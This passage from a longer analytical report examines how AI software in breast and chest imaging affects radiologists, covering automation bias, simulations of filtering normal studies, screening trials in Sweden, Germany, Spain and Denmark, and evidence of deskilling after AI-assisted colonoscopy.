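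That advice has a drawback, however, because the software flagged nearly 42% of all women at the looser threshold in Milch and colleagues' comparison. Readers in the British experiment took a median of 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none. Some of the difference may be because the mammograms with more marks were more complicated, but Taib and colleagues also warn against changes that add marks.

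These calculations are only an illustration, because they combine results from different products, readers and groups of patients. The 32-point drop is especially uncertain outside the experiment, because unaided readers found most of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, which left room for a large fall in detection. If the cancers that AI misses in practice are mostly ones that humans also overlook, the drop will be smaller. For example, a reader who would find only 20% of them unaided cannot lose more than 20 points.

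The loss could also be larger in a clinic than in the experiment. Two-thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' test set had cancer, which probably made readers more suspicious than usual. Kunar's volunteers relied far more heavily on the absence of a box when cancer was rare. A screening reader who sees thousands of unmarked, healthy mammograms for every unmarked cancer has little opportunity to learn that the software can be wrong when it marks nothing.

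A second human reader might not remove the problem. If two readers each had a sensitivity of 71% and missed cancers independently, at least one of them would find 92% of the cancers. If each had a sensitivity of 39%, the figure would be 63%, a loss of 29 points compared with 32 for a single reader. In reality, their misses are not independent, because a faint cancer is hard for both to see, so the 92% and 63% are too high. A second reader who sees the same unmarked image may also draw the same conclusion from the missing mark. In the Swedish experiment, both readers withdrew many correct recalls after seeing the AI's results.

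The formula also treats m and L as independent, although improving the software might change both. If the software misses fewer cancers, readers have more reason to trust a negative result, and they may lose more than 32 points on the remaining misses. In the 14% example, halving the miss rate would leave the overall loss unchanged if the loss on those misses doubled to 64 points.

Readers may also keep trusting the software after it becomes less reliable. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the Austrian radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to an AI system performing well may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine changes the AI's performance. In the formula, m would then rise while L stayed at the level set by the readers' earlier experience.

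## Simulations and silent trials of software that removes normal studies

Researchers can estimate which studies the software would remove without affecting patients. In a simulation, they run it on old studies, take the radiologists' original decisions, and change the result to "normal" for every study that scores below the cut-off. In a silent trial, they run it on current studies but show its output to nobody, and radiologists read everything as usual. A silent trial tests the software on the hospital's current machines, patients and poor-quality images, which an old archive may not represent.

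In both designs, unlike with a working filter, radiologists have read every study that the software would have removed, so researchers can count the abnormalities among them.

Neither design can detect a change in how radiologists read, because no radiologist works from the filtered list. Both rely on the assumption that radiologists reading a shorter list with a higher proportion of abnormal studies would keep the same decision threshold, search for as long and be just as tired. In a simulation, such as Yoo and colleagues' filtering of Korean chest radiographs, this assumption also means that detections and false alarms cannot rise, because the filter can only change "abnormal" readings to "normal".

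### A year of chest radiographs at five British sites

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial product silently at five NHS hospital sites for 12 months. It analysed 63,083 chest radiographs of adults and rated 12,422 of them (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%, so about two-thirds of the normal radiographs would have stayed on the radiologists' list. Removing the radiographs it rated as normal would have raised the share of abnormal studies on that list from about 47% to 57%, a modest change compared with those in the prevalence experiments.

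The researchers compared the software's ratings with the radiologists' reports, which a language-processing program had sorted into normal and abnormal. The software had rated about 750 radiographs normal whose reports the program had labelled abnormal. Expert reviewers excluded 412 cases in which the program had mislabelled the report, and found that the software had made 31 clinically significant misses among the rest. Most involved subtle or overlapping lesions, but these were visible to humans, since radiologists had reported them.

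If the radiologist and the software both missed an abnormality, the study would have counted that as agreement. The 31 misses therefore measure the loss to patients compared with current practice, and the removed studies may have contained other abnormalities that nobody noticed.

Storey and colleagues put the rate of clinically significant misses at 0.05%, or 31 of 63,083 radiographs. But a radiologist would still have read four-fifths of those radiographs. Among the 12,422 that the software would have removed, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. With so few misses, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 590 and one in 280.

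A software vendor's earlier evaluation, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), reports its errors in the same way. The software wrongly rated 36 radiographs as normal, which is 0.77% of all the radiographs but about 4% of those it rated normal. Radiologists who audited the errors considered none of them clinically significant. This is weak evidence of greater safety than in the silent trial, because the software rated only about 935 radiographs normal. At a rate of one clinically significant miss in 400, we would expect two or three among that many, and would see none about one time in ten.

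Even the rate of abnormal studies among those removed can be misleading. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviewed 11 papers, one of which tested software on about a million radiographs in India. The software would have removed 99.8% of them. By the review's count, only 0.1% of the removed radiographs were abnormal, but these made up a third of all the abnormal radiographs. The rate was low only because abnormal radiographs were so rare.

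A patient whose study the software removes needs to know how often removed studies contain serious abnormalities. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software also needs to know what share of all serious abnormalities would be in the studies it removes. The silent trial's 97% sensitivity doesn't measure that share, because it counts trivial abnormalities along with serious ones.

Storey and colleagues conclude more cautiously that nearly a fifth of the radiographs could move down the queue. A radiologist would still read them, so the 31 patients would have waited longer for a diagnosis instead of receiving a normal result.

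### Whether the software misses worse things

Two readers with the same sensitivity can miss very different things. Plesner, Müller and colleagues compared the misses of a commercial product with those of radiologists in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). They used one chest radiograph from each of 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of the radiographs (62.8%) to be abnormal, and the original radiology reports had identified 87.2% of these as abnormal.

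The researchers set the software's cut-off to match the sensitivity of the reports, so each missed 158 abnormal radiographs. A chest radiologist then graded the misses without knowing which came from the software and which from the reports.

| Grade of the missed finding | Missed by the software | Missed in the radiology report | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 | 0.01 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 | 0.46 |
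| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 | 0.11 |

According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a finding counted as critical if the grader would have called the referring doctor immediately, checked whether the doctor had already acted on it, or explicitly asked for follow-up imaging. Critical findings made up 17% of the software's misses and 9% of the radiologists'.

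Plesner's explanation is that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's situation, and the software does not. Knowing the situation may help them notice what matters, but it may also lead them to leave out a harmless finding that the patient's doctors already know about. The comparison would count that omission as a miss. If many of the 100 insignificant misses were deliberate omissions, the radiologists noticed more than 87.2% of the abnormal radiographs, and the researchers matched the software to too low a standard.

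A hospital would not use a filter that removed one abnormal radiograph in eight. At sensitivities of 95.4% or more, the software missed critical findings in at most 1.1% of the abnormal radiographs, the same rate as the radiologists. At a sensitivity of 98%, it would have removed 385 of the 730 normal radiographs and about 25 abnormal ones, which together make up a fifth of all the radiographs.

Software that misses critical findings only as often as radiologists do could still make patients less safe, because radiologists would continue to miss findings in the radiographs left on their list. If the software and the radiologists each missed critical findings in 1.1% of abnormal radiographs, the combined rate could range from 1.1%, if they missed them in the same radiographs, to 2.2%, if they never did. To measure the added risk, researchers would need to count the critical findings that radiologists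 had reported in radiographs the software would remove.

### From early mammography filters to the French simulation

In 2019, Yala and colleagues simulated a filter on 26,540 screening mammograms from one American centre. Based on the rates Sossavi and colleagues give, the filter would have missed one of about 173 cancers that the radiologists had detected and avoided about 190 of 1,900 recalls.

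In 2021, Raya-Povedano and colleagues simulated a more drastic scheme, in which radiologists would read only the most suspicious 30% of studies. AuntMinnie reported that the researchers acknowledged a simulation could not show how radiologists would perform when given only those studies.

A French simulation tested whether software could reduce second readings. In France, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms that the first has called normal or benign. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that researchers applied software to 55,589 screening mammograms from 42,419 women aged 50 to 74, and it rated 76.6% of them low risk. According to the registry entry on MedPath, the mammograms came from six centres and dated from 2015 to 2019, which allowed two years of follow-up.

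Second readings apparently led to 183 additional recalls and 12 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologists probably made the recall decisions, although Murphy attributes them to the software. The registry entry on Syfrah describes a study of which examinations with a normal or benign first result the service could leave out of the second reading.

Only one of the 12 cancers was in the low-risk group, so the service would have avoided about 42,600 second readings and missed one cancer. Among the other 13,000 mammograms, second readings found 11 cancers, or one in about 1,200. These results strongly support shifting effort away from the low-risk group, although one cancer is too few to measure the risk precisely. The true rate in that group could be as high as about one cancer in 7,600 second readings.

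The French results are less informative about removing a study from human reading altogether. A radiologist had already read each of these mammograms and found nothing suspicious, so the software would remove only a second opinion. The British GEMINI researchers modelled a similar use, in which software replaced the second reader on some studies. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, one version cut the reading workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine double reading had found, while another cut it by 37% and missed none.

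The simulation on the French data also can't measure whether second readers would find more cancers on a shorter list. RT Medical reports 0.47 interval cancers per 1,000 low-risk mammograms and 2.16 per 1,000 among the others, or about 20 and 28 cancers. Two radiologists had passed all of these mammograms. With the low-risk mammograms removed, the cancers that second readers can find would be about four times as common, which might make the readers more alert and help them catch some of the 28. The simulation counts all 28 as missed because it reuses the readers' original decisions.

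### What the pooled results measure

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 papers covering 1.03 million screening examinations. With filtering and related forms of triage, screening with AI found 2% more cancers per woman screened than ordinary reading did (detection ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07) and recalled 11% fewer women (recall ratio 0.89, 0.82 to 0.96). These schemes cut initial readings by 44% to 70%.

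A simulated filter cannot produce a detection ratio above 1, so something else must have raised the average. Six of the papers, by Yala, Dahlblom, Lauritzen, Leibig, Seker and the MASAI researchers, tested some form of triage. The ratios in the table are calculated from the rates in the review.

| | What the software did | Detection ratio | Recall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yala | Removed low-risk studies | 0.99 | 0.90 |
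| Dahlblom | Removed low-risk studies | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Lauritzen | Removed low-risk studies, recalled high-risk women | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Leibig | Removed low-risk studies, recalled high-risk women | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Seker | Removed low-risk studies, recalled high-risk women | 1.47 | 0.71 |
| MASAI | Chose one reader or two, removed nothing | 1.20 | 1.05 |

Sossavi and colleagues pooled only one scheme per paper, so for the Dahlblom and Seker papers, which tested several, they may have used a different scheme from the one shown. In the two simulations of filtering alone, it detected slightly fewer cancers than ordinary reading. Every ratio above 1 came either from software that also recalled women by itself or from MASAI, a trial in which radiologists read every study.

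Automatic recall can increase the number of cancers detected in a simulation when the software flags a woman whom the radiologists had cleared but who was later diagnosed with cancer. Counting such a cancer as detected assumes that further tests would have found it at the time. Seker and colleagues also tuned a cut-off on the same data they used to test the software, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new patients.

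The researchers' choice of cut-off also explains why the detection ratios for filtering are close to 1. Yala and colleagues set the cut-off at the lowest score given to any cancer that radiologists had detected in a separate validation set, so the filter lost none of the detected cancers in that set. A ratio near 1 on new mammograms showed that the cut-off still worked. But even poor software could achieve this ratio with a cut-off so low that it removed few studies, so the software's quality should be judged by how many studies it can remove without losing cancers.

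Dahlblom and colleagues instead chose in advance a cut-off that would remove about half of the examinations. Their filter lost about 5% of the cancers that ordinary double reading had detected (p = 0.03).

The lower recall rate in these simulations is also partly a result of their design, because removing a study can cancel a recall but can't cause one. If readers of the filtered lists recalled about 12% more women than the simulations assume, the 11% reduction would disappear. That increase is near the bottom of the range estimated earlier, from the Swedish experiment, for the rise in false alarms when prevalence doubles. Readers who became more willing to recall women would also find more cancers, and the simulations leave out both effects.

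### Protection from bad advice, at the price of a second look

When software removes a study, no radiologist reads it, so a missing flag can't mislead one, but no radiologist can correct the software's mistake either. Two of the Danish radiographs that RSNA describes show how much the effect of such a mistake can vary. In one, a 49-year-old woman had a faint rib fracture that both the software and the radiology report missed, so filtering would have changed nothing. In the other, a 67-year-old woman had a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. Her radiologist reported it and referred her for CT, but at 98% sensitivity the software would have removed the study.

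Taib and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison between filtering mammograms and giving readers misleading prompts. Readers detected 71% of the cancers the software had missed when they read without it, but only 39% when they used it. A filter would have cut detection to zero, so it would have caused readers to miss more than twice as many additional cancers in this set as the misleading prompts did.

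A hospital can, however, set the cut-off for filtering lower than the threshold for marking. At the looser threshold in Milch and colleagues' comparison, filtering would remove 6.0% of cancers and, with Taib's figures, lower overall sensitivity by about 4.3 percentage points, about half of the 8.2-point loss from missing marks at the stricter threshold. These figures leave out the extra cancers that readers might find with the help of correct marks. They may also overstate the loss from filtering, since cancers that score below a very low cut-off are probably harder for people to see too.

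## Screening trials and observation of routine practice

In screening trials and routine practice, radiologists work with the software switched on, so the results include the effect of any change in how they read. But the results also include the software's other effects, and in most of these programmes someone still read the studies that the software rated as normal.

### CAD in American clinics

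The longest record of prompts in routine use comes from American clinics, where radiologists read every mammogram and computer-aided detection (CAD) added marks. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) followed 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002. Seven of them started using CAD, and their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Their sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could be due to chance. Their biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, while their cancer detection rate hardly changed.

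In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman, Wellman and colleagues examined readings by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was nearly identical. Because radiologists who use CAD may differ from those who don't, Lehman and colleagues also compared readings with and without CAD by the same 107 radiologists. Among these radiologists, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). For a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers without CAD, that would mean finding about 78% with it, though the interval runs from 66% to just under 87%.

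This result is the most direct sign from routine practice that prompts may cause harm. But CAD use was not randomized, and a radiologist who used CAD at one clinic and not at another also saw different patients and worked with different equipment. Automation bias would mainly cause misses among the cancers that CAD left unmarked, and an overall odds ratio doesn't show whether the extra misses were among those cancers.

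### Half the readings in Sweden

In the AI group of the Swedish MASAI trial, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the studies scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, as Lund University explains. In the control group, two radiologists read every study without AI. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of removing the second reader for studies scored 1 to 9 and giving radiologists the AI's scores and marks.

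*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and that the reading workload fell by 44%. If every control study was read exactly twice, only about one study in eight in the AI group had a second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a pooled recall rate 8% higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 1% lower to 17% higher.

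Interval cancers are a more direct measure of whether radiologists missed fewer cancers than the number found at screening, because the extra cancers found may be slow-growing ones that could have waited for the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). In this trial of about 106,000 women, that is roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it.

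Gommers and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20% in the interval cancer rate, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just below that. The result is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, but it isn't evidence of a decrease. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was too small to show one. If the true rate were 18% higher with AI, about one more woman in every 3,200 screened would have an interval cancer.

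Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI (p = 0.03). This doesn't by itself show that they missed fewer cancers, because sensitivity rises whenever they find more at screening, even if no interval cancer is avoided. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women detected at screening and only 0.2 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra detections did not replace interval cancers within two years. Some may prevent cancers that would have appeared later, but a single screening round can't show this.

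The interval-cancer result is more reassuring about automation bias because the AI group had little more than half as many human readings, which left fewer chances for someone to notice a cancer the software had missed. If radiologists had also become much more careless with low-scoring studies, the interval-cancer rate should have risen. It might not have risen noticeably, however, if the software missed few cancers or missed only those that radiologists rarely find either.

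According to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, software in the Capital Region of Denmark has likewise assigned each study to one or two radiologists since November 2021, and it marks lesions only in those read by two. Recalls fell by about 20%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* attributes such differences between programmes to where each sets its cut-off and how it resolves disagreements. The Danish figures compare screening before and after the software arrived, so other changes over those years may have contributed.

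### A "normal" tag and a late alert in Germany

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. They placed an examination in the AI group if at least one reader submitted the report through the AI viewer. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in that group, only one reader did, so the other reader, working without AI support, could catch a cancer even if the software had misled the one who used it.

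The viewer could influence a reader at two points. Before the reader opened a study, the worklist tagged it "normal" if the software rated it highly unsuspicious, as it did for 59% of the AI group. If the reader judged a study normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert then marked the suspicious region and prompted the reader to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this alert a safety net.

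The software rated 3,959 studies in the AI group as suspicious enough for an alert. The alert appeared in 2,233 of them, and readers changed their assessment in 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed those cancers. That claim is probably too strong, because the other reader might have flagged some of the same women independently.

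Readers rejected the alert in the remaining 1,156 studies, slightly more than half, so they often kept their original decision when the software contradicted it. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, and only follow-up over two or three years can show how many.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4, so the conclusion depends on the adjustment.

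#### How radiologists sorted themselves

Eisemann and colleagues needed the adjustment because of what they call reading-behaviour bias. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing a viewer. Some read all the studies tagged normal in the AI viewer, which could present them one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software had practical advantages for suspicious cases, because it could enlarge all four views of the breasts together and its annotations were easier to show to colleagues at the consensus conference, where the readers and a head radiologist decide on recall.

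As a result, studies with cancer were more likely to end up in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to comparisons where the same readers contributed similar kinds of studies to both groups. They also ran a placebo analysis, where no AI effect should have appeared, and found a difference of 0.8%. The confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

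Sorting this way also created something close to a filtered list. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 studies tagged normal and 2,836 among the 199,763 untagged studies. A radiologist who left the untagged studies until last would have had a list with a cancer rate of about 1.4%, more than double the programme's 0.6%. The published results do not separate these radiologists from the others, so they can't show whether such a list changed how anyone read.

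#### Cancers among studies tagged normal

The software rated the studies in both groups, but only radiologists who used the AI system saw the tags. The studies tagged normal therefore offer a rare chance to look for automation bias in routine work. The rates in this table are the counts reported by Eisemann and colleagues divided by the number of tagged studies in each group.

| Studies rated normal by the software | AI group | Control group |
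|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to the consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) |
| Biopsied | 82 (0.05%) | 86 (0.08%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1 in 7,745) | 25 (1 in 4,287) |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer in these studies 55% as often as those in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. Automation bias could explain this difference if radiologists who saw the tag looked less carefully or dismissed faint signs.

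Chance could also explain the difference. The AI group had 59% of the tagged studies, so with equal rates it should have had about 27 of the 45 cancers. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 15 (p ≈ 0.07). The data are compatible with anything from no difference to a rate about 70% lower in the AI group.

The way studies entered the groups could also explain the difference. A radiologist might have opened a study tagged normal in the AI viewer, noticed something suspicious and switched to the usual software to examine it properly. If neither reader submitted a report through the AI viewer, the study counted as a control. Eisemann and colleagues describe radiologists switching because of the tag, not because of what they saw in the image, so this is conjecture. But the practical reasons for switching would apply here too, and seven cancers changing groups this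 way would produce the whole gap even if no one had missed a cancer.

The consensus figures don't show whether the normal tag made readers dismissive. If it had, the AI group should have sent a smaller share of tagged studies to the conference than the control group did, but the shares were almost equal. However, the AI group sent 23% of its untagged studies to the conference and the control group only 18%, and alerts account for at most one of those five percentage points. Compared with how readily they referred other studies, then, radiologists in the AI group were somewhat reluctant to refer the tagged ones. This could reflect automation bias, but it could also arise if the radiologists who referred most often used the AI viewer for everything while the others used it only for studies tagged normal.

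Reading times are just as ambiguous. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on studies tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged images were presumably easier, and Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group. They acknowledge that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce recalls, since a radiologist who trusts it is less likely to recall a healthy woman, but the same trust could lead a radiologist to dismiss one of the rare cancers.

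Even if automation bias caused the whole difference, it would have prevented about 16 detections in the AI group, far fewer than the 204 cancers detected after radiologists accepted an alert. Both groups may also have overlooked cancers in the tagged studies, and these will appear only as interval cancers or at the next screening round.

### Reading only flagged studies in Spain

AITIC, the trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, came closer than the other programmes to showing what happens when radiologists read only flagged studies. In the AI strategy, the software scored each study from 1 to 10, and two radiologists with AI support read only those scoring above 7. In parallel, two radiologists without AI read every study, so no woman's result depended on the software alone.

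OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the software removed 19,917 of 31,301 studies and left 11,384 for the radiologists.

| | Ordinary double reading | Flagged studies only, with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Cancers among women recalled | 13.2% | 13.2% |

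The recall rate must have missed the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary reading, because the researchers allowed a relative increase of 5% and the actual increase was nearly 15%. OncoDaily reports that it missed the standard, but AuntMinnie reports that it was met.

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Ordinary reading missed 54 of them and the AI strategy missed 24. In 11 of those 24 cases, the software had removed the study from the radiologists' reading. Nine of the 11 were tomosynthesis studies, which use a series of X-ray images to show the breast in thin slices. In the other 13 cases, the radiologists read the study and did not recall the woman.

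On the same flagged studies, ordinary reading found 187 cancers and the AI strategy found 228. These counts give no sign that working through a flagged list made radiologists overlook more cancers overall, though AITIC cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the AI support.

The radiologists in the AI strategy must also have raised more false alarms on the flagged studies than ordinary reading did, because the filter could only reduce recalls, yet the total rose from about 1,500 to 1,720. The reported figures don't include how many recalls the filter prevented, but the German control group recalled about 1.1% of the studies that its software rated normal. At that rate, ordinary reading in Córdoba would have recalled about 215 women from the studies the software removed, and the AI strategy would have recalled roughly a third more women from the flagged studies than ordinary reading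 did.

A looser decision threshold explains only part of the gain in detection. In the equal-width model used earlier, loosening the threshold enough to produce that increase in false alarms would lead radiologists to detect about 12 more cancers, but the AI strategy found 41 more than ordinary reading on the flagged studies. This estimate is rough because it uses a German recall rate and leaves out cancers that both strategies missed. Still, the radiologists seem to have become better at telling cancers from healthy tissue on these studies, probably because of the prompts.

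The results differed by type of imaging, which also suggests that the change in prevalence does not fully explain them. Among women who had ordinary mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 and recalled an additional 1.3% of women. With tomosynthesis, both rates stayed about the same. The software removed a similar share of studies in both groups, 62% and 65.5%, so a response to prevalence should have appeared in both. The tomosynthesis figures may hide a modest response, since the filter would have prevented some recalls while radiologists who had become more suspicious added others.

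AITIC can't show how many cancers both strategies missed. Each woman was screened under both, so an interval cancer would count against both. The radiologists presumably also knew that colleagues were reading every study in the ordinary way, and might behave differently if they were the only human readers.

### Too little trust in Stockholm

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm found signs of the opposite of automation bias. Two radiologists read every study without seeing the AI results. The software acted as an independent reader and could send a study to the consensus discussion by itself, as described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists in the discussion then decided whether to recall the woman.

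AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports how these decisions varied with the source of the flag. The last column of the table is the product of the two reported percentages.

| Who flagged the study | Recalled after discussion | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
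| Both radiologists, not the software | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| Software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Software and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

After consensus discussion, women flagged only by the software were recalled about a third as often as women flagged by one radiologist, but cancer was more than six times as common among those recalled. The comparison with one radiologist is based on a substantial number of cases, with 263 recalls from 1,858 flagged studies, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

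The 22% applies only to the women the radiologists chose to recall, so it doesn't show that they should have recalled many more of those flagged by the software. If they recalled the few with a visible abnormality and passed the rest, the next woman they would have recalled might have had a far lower chance of cancer. The researchers similarly caution that these mammograms may have shown less obvious signs, so the low recall rate need not reflect mistrust of the software. Data on interval cancers among the women not recalled would help distinguish the two explanations.

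When both radiologists flagged a study but the software did not, more than half of the women were recalled, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. If the radiologists had given more weight to the missing flag, they would have spared many healthy women further tests but missed a few cancers. So the discussion seems to have relied on human opinion whether or not the software had flagged the study, at least where radiologists had already formed their own view.

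ScreenTrustCAD is consistent with the experiments in which wrong advice misled readers, because those readers had the software's marks or suggestions while they interpreted the images, whereas the Stockholm radiologists first read without them. The results suggest that trust in the software depends on the reading procedure as well as on the people using it.

### Why good averages can hide missed cancers

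In *Satisfaction with AI*, an educational exhibit at a radiology meeting, Yen (2023) uses the title phrase for a radiologist's error of being misled by a negative AI result. Despite the name, this error is automation bias, not satisfaction of search. Yen presents findings that software missed and lists conditions that such products look for, including bleeding inside the skull, spinal and rib fractures, blood clots in the lung and free air in the abdomen. These cases, selected for teaching, show that software can miss such findings and that a trusting radiologist could miss them too. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the studies in which a radiologist corrected the software.

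Trials have the denominators that case exhibits lack, but they usually combine the cancers the software marked with those it missed. In MASAI, about 420 women in the AI group had a cancer found at screening or in the interval afterwards. If the software left 40 of those cancers unmarked, and radiologists' sensitivity for them fell by 32 percentage points, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment, radiologists would have missed about 13 cancers that they could have found without AI. Finding 87 more among the other 380 cancers would still have produced the trial's actual gain of about 74 detections and the same published detection rate.

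The interval-cancer result could not rule out this bias either. If all 13 cancers had later appeared as interval cancers, the AI group would have had 82 with the bias and 69 without it. Chance could easily produce a difference of 13 in a trial of this size, and both figures are below the control group's 93.

The cancers found because of the software and those missed because of it also occur in different women, and may differ in importance. In PRAIM, 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm. A detection rate counts every cancer equally, but detecting such a cancer early would not make up for an aggressive tumour that a radiologist dismissed because the software had marked nothing.

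## Evidence on lasting loss of skill

Some radiologists fear a harm that develops more slowly than the screening trials were designed to detect. If software removes normal studies from their lists for years, radiologists may lose their sense of how much healthy tissue varies between people, and trainees who start on filtered lists may never acquire it. Both would then find it harder to recognise that an odd-looking shadow is harmless.

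A loss of skill is easy to confuse with a change of decision threshold. In the equal-width model, if the radiologists in Milch and colleagues' comparison lowered their threshold to suit a doubled prevalence, they would recall about 11% of healthy women instead of 6.7%, but they would also find more cancers. If their threshold stayed the same but ordinary tissue came to look slightly more suspicious to them, so that the separation between normal and abnormal studies shrank from 2.7 to 2.4, they would recall about 11.5% of healthy women and find no more cancers than before. A service that tracked only recalls would see almost the same rise in both cases, although only the second is a loss of skill. A lowered threshold should also rise again fairly soon after a return to unfiltered lists, while lost knowledge would presumably take longer to rebuild.

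Dependence on the software's marks is a separate problem. A radiologist who relies on them still sees every normal study, and the harm appears when the marks are wrong or missing.

### A breast radiologist's worry

The best-known statement of the fear of losing skill is a consultant breast radiologist's remark that "you don't know what normal looks like anymore". Wu quotes the remark in *Is AI Replacing the Work of Skilled Radiologists?*, and it apparently comes from research for a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham. *Artificial intelligence (AI) and the future of work in the professions* (Wu, 2026) describes two cases of AI in NHS imaging. Wu held 19 semi-structured interviews with AI developers, NHS managers and consultant-level professionals, and 16 more with people elsewhere in the industry.

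The software in both cases only supported human decisions, so the consultant was predicting the effects of filtering rather than reporting observed ones. The prediction was that radiologists would see fewer images and a narrower range of them. A hospital could avoid the first problem by giving each radiologist a longer list of flagged studies, but that would not widen the range.

Interviews like these can show that experienced people take a risk seriously and how they think it would arise, but not how common the worry is. Wu did not choose the interviewees to represent all radiologists or report how many of them shared it. A survey could estimate how common it is, but would still collect opinions about skill rather than measure it. Wu notes that hospital audits can suggest the software is more accurate than the professionals using it believe. These professionals' impressions of their own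 accuracy may be no more reliable.

### Colonoscopy without AI, after AI had arrived

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI, and it concerned colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, and endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers.

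Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that had joined a trial in late 2021 of AI software that marks polyps on the screen. The centres then used the software on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

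The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms made little difference. The team told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

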